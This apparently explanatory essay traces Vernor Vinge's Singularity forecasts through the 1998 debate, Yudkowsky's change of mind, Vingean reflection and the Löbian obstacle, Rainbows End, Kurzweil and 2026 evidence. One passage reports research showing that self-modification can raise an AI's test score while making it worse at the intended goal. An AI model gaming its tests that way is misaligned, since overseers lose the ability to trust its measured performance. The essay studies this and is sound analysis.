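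Vinge hardly answered this in his reply to More, which was mostly about the possibility that human-level machines would never arrive. He came closer in his reply to the novelist Gregory Benford, who had said that those who went through the Singularity would still depend on everyone else for necessities. Vinge thought that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure. If he was right, the constraints More described would slow them only until then. More made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robots when the superintelligence arrived, so the two men disagreed largely about what would be available to it. Neither tried to estimate how long it would take to build whatever was missing.

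In a message to the list, Vinge ranked the outcomes by how he would have bet on 15 September 1998, though he called such a bet "really foolish". The first was a very hard takeoff arising from computing spread finely over many small devices. The second was no Singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification, the joining of people to computers, tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle merging of humanity and its machines into one superorganism.

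Hanson had tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's concept, but he gave up at this point and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge's more dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come were apparently not part of the concept, and Hanson complained that Vinge wouldn't elaborate on or defend them. The complaint was a little unfair, since Vinge's reasons for expecting rapid change were in his 1993 essay. But Hanson was right that the idea had become very hard to test. Nobody in the debate proposed a way to measure how understandable an advance is, and almost any evidence would be consistent with a theory whose two most likely outcomes are a takeoff within days and no takeoff at all.

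### Yudkowsky changes his mind

The most enthusiastic comment came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen during the debate. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the list, Yudkowsky (1998) described borrowing Vinge's collection from a library and reaching the note on page 47 about the place where extrapolation breaks down. He immediately thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

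In his comment for Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He reasoned that nobody had yet worked out what is ultimately good, and that superintelligent minds would be better at working it out, more likely to be influenced by the answer and better able to act on it. He concluded that the best thing people could do was create such minds. He also opposed giving an AI fixed goals. He argued that an order to serve humans would be no protection if the machine's idea of "serve" or "human" could drift. He hoped that a machine whose goals had only logical support would stop working if its reasoning went wrong.

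All this assumes that moral questions have true answers. Yudkowsky said so openly, and admitted that if they don't, he "could be suicidally wrong". The argument also assumes that a mind that discovers what is right will care about it, which he passed over quickly. Bostrom's maker of park benches, in the same set of comments, could know all of moral philosophy and still go on making benches.

Vinge replied that he felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and took this as a reason to be careful with it. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge noted that many of the most successful ideologies had paired those two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that sometimes they are true, and that people should watch events as they unfold.

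In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky was still sure that "the Powers will be ethical", borrowing the word "Powers" from *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but he had already stopped taking this to mean that people would survive. He thought an ethical Power might take them apart for their atoms simply because that was efficient. He said he would work for the Singularity anyway, and that his dedication would hardly change whether he put the chance of such outcomes at zero or at 90%. He also told the list that with a computer as powerful as a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a superhuman AI within five years.

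In 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superintelligence. Over the next few years he stopped believing that a superintelligence would be ethical by default, and in autobiographical essays of 2008 he described that belief as a grave mistake. He had come to think that a mind could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, so its makers would have to give it good ones. The institute turned to working out how to do that, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

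This change of mind made Vinge's problem more urgent. If greater intelligence doesn't lead to good goals, people have to decide whether to trust a mind before they switch it on, even though they can't foresee what it will do.

### Losing to Deep Blue

Yudkowsky and his colleagues named several ideas after Vinge. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped to set up, explains the basic one using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. By building a better player than themselves, its builders therefore gave up the ability to predict its moves. The principle holds only where perfect play is out of reach. An adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not surprise them with better moves.

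People may still be able to predict some things. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will make, so you give each one a probability of 5%. Now replace Deep Blue with a player that chooses at random using those odds. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both players. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat the random player, even if your forecasts for the two stay identical on every turn.

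A surprising move also means something different in each case. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought was poor, you have probably underrated it, whereas the same move from the random player is probably just poor. Your forecast of the result can differ from your forecast of the moves only because you can't work out where each move leads, and so can't infer the result from the moves.

This mixture of ignorance about the steps and confidence about the result is called Vingean uncertainty. The Deep Blue example refutes the strong form of Vinge's unknowability claim, but not the milder form. It shows that people can know something important about a player far better than themselves, but they know it because the rules of chess define the goal Deep Blue's programmers built it to achieve. A superintelligence's goal may be uncertain, a problem that also weakened Bostrom's forecasts.

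A reader commenting on the Arbital entry objected that people could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true, but the calculation would take too long to matter. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

### Trusting a smarter successor

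An AI that builds a better AI, or rewrites its own program, has to approve the new design without knowing everything it will do. Deep Blue's programmers were in the same position, but they had good reason to think the program would play to win because they understood how it searched for moves. Arbital uses the name *Vingean reflection* for this kind of reasoning about a mind whose exact thoughts and actions the reasoner can't predict. In a formal proof, the builder may not mention its successor's particular actions, so it has to prove something general, such as "whatever action the successor takes, the goal will be met".

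In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the simplest case they could, in which an agent acts only when it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. They wanted such agents to "tile", meaning that each would build a successor with the same standards. Proving the successor safe looks easy at first, because it will act only if it has proved that its action achieves the goal, so whatever it does will achieve the goal.

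That last step assumes that anything the successor proves is true. If parent and successor use the same system of logic, the parent has to trust its own system, and Löb's theorem prevents this. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, the theorem strengthens the self-referential reasoning behind Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent system strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove.

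The Löbian obstacle is that the parent needs this kind of sentence for every action its successor might take, but by Löb's theorem it can have the sentence only for actions it has already proved safe itself. The purpose of building a smarter successor is to get actions the parent hasn't thought of. The parent also can't adopt a general rule that everything it proves is true, because it could then prove every statement, including the false ones.

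A parent machine can sometimes prove that a weaker system of logic is reliable and build a successor that uses it. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the last, the reverse of an intelligence explosion. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this loss by building an endless line of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set level of proving power. The paper also suggests letting the successor think but not act, for example by limiting which parts of its own program a machine may rewrite, which is safer but gives up much of the purpose of building a successor.

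Another objection is that real agents shouldn't work like this at all. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent has to start from assumed probabilities about its surroundings and even its own memory, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. This is a good objection to requiring proof before acting. It also offers a way round the obstacle, because the researcher Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities.

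Armstrong didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched first results of this kind in *Understanding Trust*. Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In the simplest version, the agent chooses a single plan that covers every situation. Demski and colleagues assume that an agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan then produces the same behaviour without rewriting and scores just as well, so the agent never has a reason to prefer changing itself.

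The proof is short because it avoids Vinge's problem, since an agent that has already settled all its future actions has no uncertainty about them. Demski and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that chooses one action at a time, but such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, the agent presses a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that its other choice is green, red has the higher expected payoff, and it can end up with $5 instead of $10. The researchers can rule out such traps by assumption, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for more realistic ones. They say theorems of this kind have "a long way to go" before they can give much practical advice.

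Few people work on tiling. In late 2024, Abram Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on it in the past and was still doing so. He took on four mentees in the spring of 2025, according to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, and in a later essay, *Coherent Care*, he was still trying to settle on an achievable next theorem. The existing theorems show that certain agents gain nothing by changing how they choose. The 2025 results don't solve the harder problem described in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is closer to Vinge's. In that problem, an AI has to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy and helpful.

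*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lowers the aim from exact proof to approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Such limits have their own danger. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that every step in a series of self-modifications can raise an AI's score on a limited test while the series makes it worse at what the test was supposed to measure.

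## Rainbows End, Kurzweil and the record of the forecasts, 2002–2026

In 1993 Vinge thought that intelligence amplification (IA), the joining of people to computers, was probably an easier way to reach superhuman ability than building the superhuman machines he is best known for predicting. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain, so engineers could add to a working mind without first understanding what it was.

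Vinge counted any improvement in finding or sharing information as amplification, so people were already doing it, mostly without noticing. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. His list of projects included human-computer teams at chess tournaments, network access that did not require people to stay in one place, and software that let a group use its members' expertise without their egos getting in the way. He thought the internet was advancing fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else.

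Vinge had also hoped that IA would prove clearly safer than AI, but he admitted that he couldn't show this. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon". In 2005 Vinge repeated a similar worry from his friend Mike Gannis, who had indicated that he would trust only himself to become a god first.

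Vinge proposed encouraging public research and spreading the benefits as widely as possible, since nobody could ban secret military work. He also hoped that researchers with amplified intelligence could keep up with events near the runaway and retain some control over them. That would work only if amplification improved about as fast as the machines did. Vinge (2010) added in *The Technological Singularity* that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, though it might come gradually.

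### San Diego in 2025

Vinge described the gradual kind in "Fast Times at Fairmont High" (2002), a novella about schoolchildren in San Diego, and in *Rainbows End* (2006), a novel set in much the same world in 2025. The novel's hero, Robert Gu, is a famous poet and a nasty man who has recovered from Alzheimer's disease and has to take remedial classes at the local high school. According to reviews collected on Macmillan's page for the novel, people now wear computers in their clothes, see the output through contact lenses, and send silent messages so easily that it feels like telepathy.

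*Synthetic Serendipity* (Vinge, 2004), a short story adapted from the novel, shows how a boy named Mike Villas uses all this. He shrugs and twitches to make his wearable computer redraw a dry canyon as a Japanese cartoon, and his friends can choose to share the view. Small network nodes scattered over the landscape work out their own positions, which keeps the pictures lined up with the ground. Where nodes are missing, the network has little information about what is there, and Mike's friends use such a gap to sneak into a theme park. Inside, a stranger who appears as a giant lizard offers Mike money to befriend certain elderly students. The lizard works for someone further up a chain of subcontractors, so Mike never learns who wants the information.

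Mike's most important class is Search and Analysis, which the novel's schools teach as "the heart of the economy". His teacher tells the students that searching is the easy part, but they still have to understand the results. They can put questions to answer boards, where people with a common interest work on problems together without pay, but a student who doesn't know what a ribosome is will get nothing from a genetics board. Singularity Weblog reports that Vinge thought schools should teach children "to learn how to learn", because nobody knows what to prepare them for. When one of the older students asks what happens if people try their hardest and it isn't good enough, the teacher hesitates, then tells her only that everyone has to play the hand they have.

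The plot of *Rainbows End* involves two projects at the University of California, San Diego. One is digitising the library by shredding the books, and Gu joins some retired professors in a protest against it. The protest is cover for a break-in at a biology laboratory, where the second project is developing "you gotta believe me" technology, which would make people believe whatever its owner wants. Alfred Vaz, one of the spies investigating this second project, is secretly running it. He thinks mind control may be the only way to stop people from destroying themselves with weapons that anyone can make.

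The spies hire a suspiciously capable hacker who appears as a rabbit. In *Vinge's Singular Vision* (2006), a review for MIT Technology Review, Stewart Brand asked whether Rabbit was an artificial intelligence and reported that Vinge planned a sequel to explore the question. The sequel never appeared. Rabbit is a later version of the Mailman in *True Names*, but this time Vinge doesn't explain what the character is. In 2007 Vinge said the novel might illustrate an optimistic future without a Singularity, depending on how one read the evidence of "incipiently transhuman players".

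The novel's forecasts for 2025 were most accurate about infrastructure. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) credits Vinge with foreseeing widespread wireless broadband, small payments of the kind Uber handles, and hackers who track people by the signals from their devices. It lists augmented-reality goggles, driverless cars and a cure for Alzheimer's disease as still missing. That slightly understates the progress on cars, since driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco. The other two forecasts were clearly wrong, as most people still look at a phone rather than through goggles, and Alzheimer's disease has no cure.

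The novel's book shredding was closer to the truth than it first seemed. Brand remarked in 2006 that the real Google was more careful with the books it scanned. But in a June 2025 ruling in the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup described how the AI company Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. Much less was lost than in the novel, because Anthropic destroyed copies bought for the purpose rather than a university's collection. Anthropic also wanted the text to train its models, whereas the novel's scanners wanted to make it searchable.

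Vinge's largest miss in the novel was expecting software to find things and people to do most of the analysis. By 2026, a student who doesn't know what a ribosome is can ask a chatbot to explain it and then help with the genetics. Vinge had seen some of this coming by 2012, when he told Stanford Medicine that drawing conclusions from the glut of data was "slipping beyond unaided humans' abilities". He suggested automatic analysis as one remedy and gave IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as an example.

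### Kurzweil's curves

In the year before *Rainbows End*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) brought a different version of the Singularity to a wide public with *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the Singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. His main evidence is what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the tendency of technologies, above all computing, to improve exponentially. When engineers reach the limits of one kind of device, they move to another and the exponential improvement continues. Kurzweil told Science Friday that computing had kept to "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" for 81 years, through relays, transistors and integrated circuits.

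Kurzweil bases his dates on such curves. He expects AI to pass the Turing test, by conversing as convincingly as a person, in 2029, and the Singularity to come in 2045. In the same interview he kept both dates, though he thought AI would probably pass the test sooner. Between those dates, he expects people to merge with their machines. According to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said this would expand our intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045. That is about twenty doublings, or one a year from 2025. If intelligence can be measured like computing power, this growth would be rapid but steady rather than runaway.

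Vinge called the superhuman mind "the essence of the Singularity" and expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" without it. He used hardware trends much as Kurzweil did to estimate when such a mind would arrive, but he didn't think they could show what would happen afterwards. In 2007 he called those events "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He also came to think that enthusiasts had paid too much attention to futures centred on people, such as amplification and uploaded minds. In 2010 he suggested that the best precedent for the Singularity might be the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. Kurzweil's merger of people and machines would then be one new form of mind among many.

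In "Three Major Singularity Schools", Yudkowsky (2007) placed Kurzweil in the school of Accelerating Change, Vinge in that of the Event Horizon, and Good and himself in that of the Intelligence Explosion. The three views support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Extending Moore's Law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 requires predicting what such minds will do, which is impossible under the strong Event Horizon view. The forecast also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take over the work, which contradicts the Intelligence Explosion view.

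Kurzweil predicted machines as able as people by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. If Good was right that such machines would soon design better ones, sixteen years is a long gap. It makes more sense if experiments, factories and human habits slow the machines down, as Max More had argued in 1998. In 2005 Vinge listed Kurzweil's book as an example of a soft takeoff, the kind he hoped for.

Kurzweil's precise dates also make his mistakes easy to find. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) quotes his 2005 prediction that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and write images directly onto the retina. Vinge put nearly the same technology in *Rainbows End* and dated it to 2025, which was also too early.

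### Thirty years, or 2030

The thirty-year forecast Vinge made in 1993 failed. When the period ended in March 2023, chatbots could pass many professional examinations, but nobody had built a mind that was better than people in general. Vinge's other forecast, a range of 2005 to 2030 that he repeated in 2003 and 2010, has four years left.

The evidence from late 2026 makes the range look much better than it did two years earlier. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly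 a working year, in the autumn of 2028. But the tasks are mostly in software and have answers that can be checked. Vinge also advised in a 2005 talk, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports more uneven results from the company's own work. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. In 2010 Vinge described the Singularity as the creation of minds that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". By that standard the Singularity hasn't happened, even if machines are far ahead in some fields.

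Forecasters disagree about how long the remaining gaps will last. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. It put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Vinge's range will probably hold if the AI Futures Project is right, but if Erdil's median is right, it will have been about a decade too early, a modest error for a forecast made in 1993.

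### Machines without partners

Chess was an early test of Vinge's preference for amplification. Good had proposed human-computer teams in 1965, as Vinge discovered when he reread Good's paper for his 2003 notes, and Garry Kasparov promoted matches between computer-assisted players in the late 1990s. In 2008 Vinge was still recommending that tournaments admit such teams. According to Reason's *Rainbows and Artificial Intelligence*, he thought this would "ease the general acceptance of the symbiosis idea". For some years the teams were stronger than computers alone, but then the programs became so good that a human partner had little to add.

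The most capable systems of 2026 are standalone AIs, and direct links between brains and computers remain mostly a medical technology. Vinge was therefore wrong that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI, at least if amplification means making a particular person superhuman. By his broader definition, which counts anyone who uses a search engine as amplified, amplification has been a huge success, but that definition makes the forecast almost impossible to get wrong.

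The two roads were also connected. Vinge had expected the internet to combine human and machine intelligence. Its users wrote an enormous amount of text, which gave AI companies much of what they needed to train stand-alone AI models.

### Higher and higher jobs

In 1993 Vinge predicted that automation would take over "higher and higher level jobs", leaving the truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". True technological unemployment would follow. In 1998 he specified that this unemployment had to persist, and that it would not count if jobs only moved to new sectors. He also named a less obvious symptom: the most effective research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers.

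OpenAI's figures fit the first and last of these. Its agents do work that recently required a trained researcher, and its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. But Vinge seems to have imagined automation moving from routine jobs to difficult ones, and AI took on programming and mathematics before most manual trades.

The 2026 figures show little sign that machines are causing lasting unemployment. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its recent range. That figure should be much higher if machines were already replacing workers on a large scale without reducing output.

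One measure, however, fits Vinge's forecast of lasting unemployment. The *International Business Times* reported in December that pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of gross domestic income, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But a falling share can also mean that profits are growing faster than wages while nearly everyone keeps a job. So far Vinge is right about the kind of work machines can do, but his unemployment forecast remains unproven.

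### "Just tweaking some parameters"

Vinge thought the decisive event might surprise even the people who caused it. In the 1993 essay he imagined one of them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic!" and saying they had only been tweaking some parameters. He returned to the idea in a 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, which Gizmodo quotes. In it, one of the researchers' experiments "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. He based this speed partly on malicious programs like the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in minutes, and partly on how much faster early humans could change things than other animals.

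The worm is a weak precedent. It spread quickly because a finished program is easy to copy, and its spread required no invention. A superhuman program might also copy itself in minutes, but somebody or something would first have to make it superhuman.

Vinge was right that adjusting and enlarging a system can produce abilities its makers did not plan. The pace has surprised specialists too. Before November 2026, even the AI Futures Project author who expected the fastest progress gave only even odds that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. But there has been no leap from catatonic to superhuman. In 2005 Vinge described a hard takeoff as one "without obvious precursors", and there are now many precursors, including several that are tracked on graphs. A very fast final stage is still possible, but it would no longer come without warning.

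### Training instead of engineering

Vinge's most successful forecast was one he introduced in 1998 as "more-than-usually-errant speculation". He wanted an early sign of whether the Singularity was coming or whether Murphy's Counterpoint, his logarithmic limit on software, would hold instead. He suggested watching how people made their most powerful systems, because disasters in large software projects would be poor evidence when some would happen in either case. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if people kept designing these systems step by step, as "software engineering". If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years the best systems might be easiest to describe in animal terms.

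The fifteen years from 1998 ended in 2013. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon adopted the method. Developers train such a network by showing it examples and adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its answers improve, instead of writing out the rules it follows. In 2005 Vinge had listed "training/teaching" among the ways people might program near the Singularity, and predicted that such software would waste far more computing power than the worst programmers of the day did. Kurzweil had expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which played a much smaller part.

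Whether Murphy's Counterpoint is false depends on the measure used, which Vinge had admitted his rule left open. If a model gains ten points on an examination each time its developers multiply its computing power by ten, its score follows the rule exactly. But over the same period the length of the tasks it can finish may double repeatedly, as METR found, and by that measure software has done far better than the rule allows. Task length is closer to Vinge's worry, which was that people would never manage large, complex projects. The test therefore favors the Singularity, though it shows only that one obstacle has not stopped progress.

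### Following the machines' work

Recent AI work in mathematics offers a first, limited check on the milder form of Vinge's unknowability claim. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about when quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones. Its system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for whom the conjecture is partly named, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that a proof-checking program had certified the result and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

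Applying this to Vinge's claim is an inference, and a proof is a favourable case for human readers because it sets out every step. Mathematicians had also chosen the question and knew what an answer would look like. An AI's plan for a company or an army need not have these advantages, and people might learn whether it was sound only by carrying it out. The system that found the proof also falls short of Vinge's definition of a superhuman mind, so his claim about what such minds would do has not yet been tested directly.
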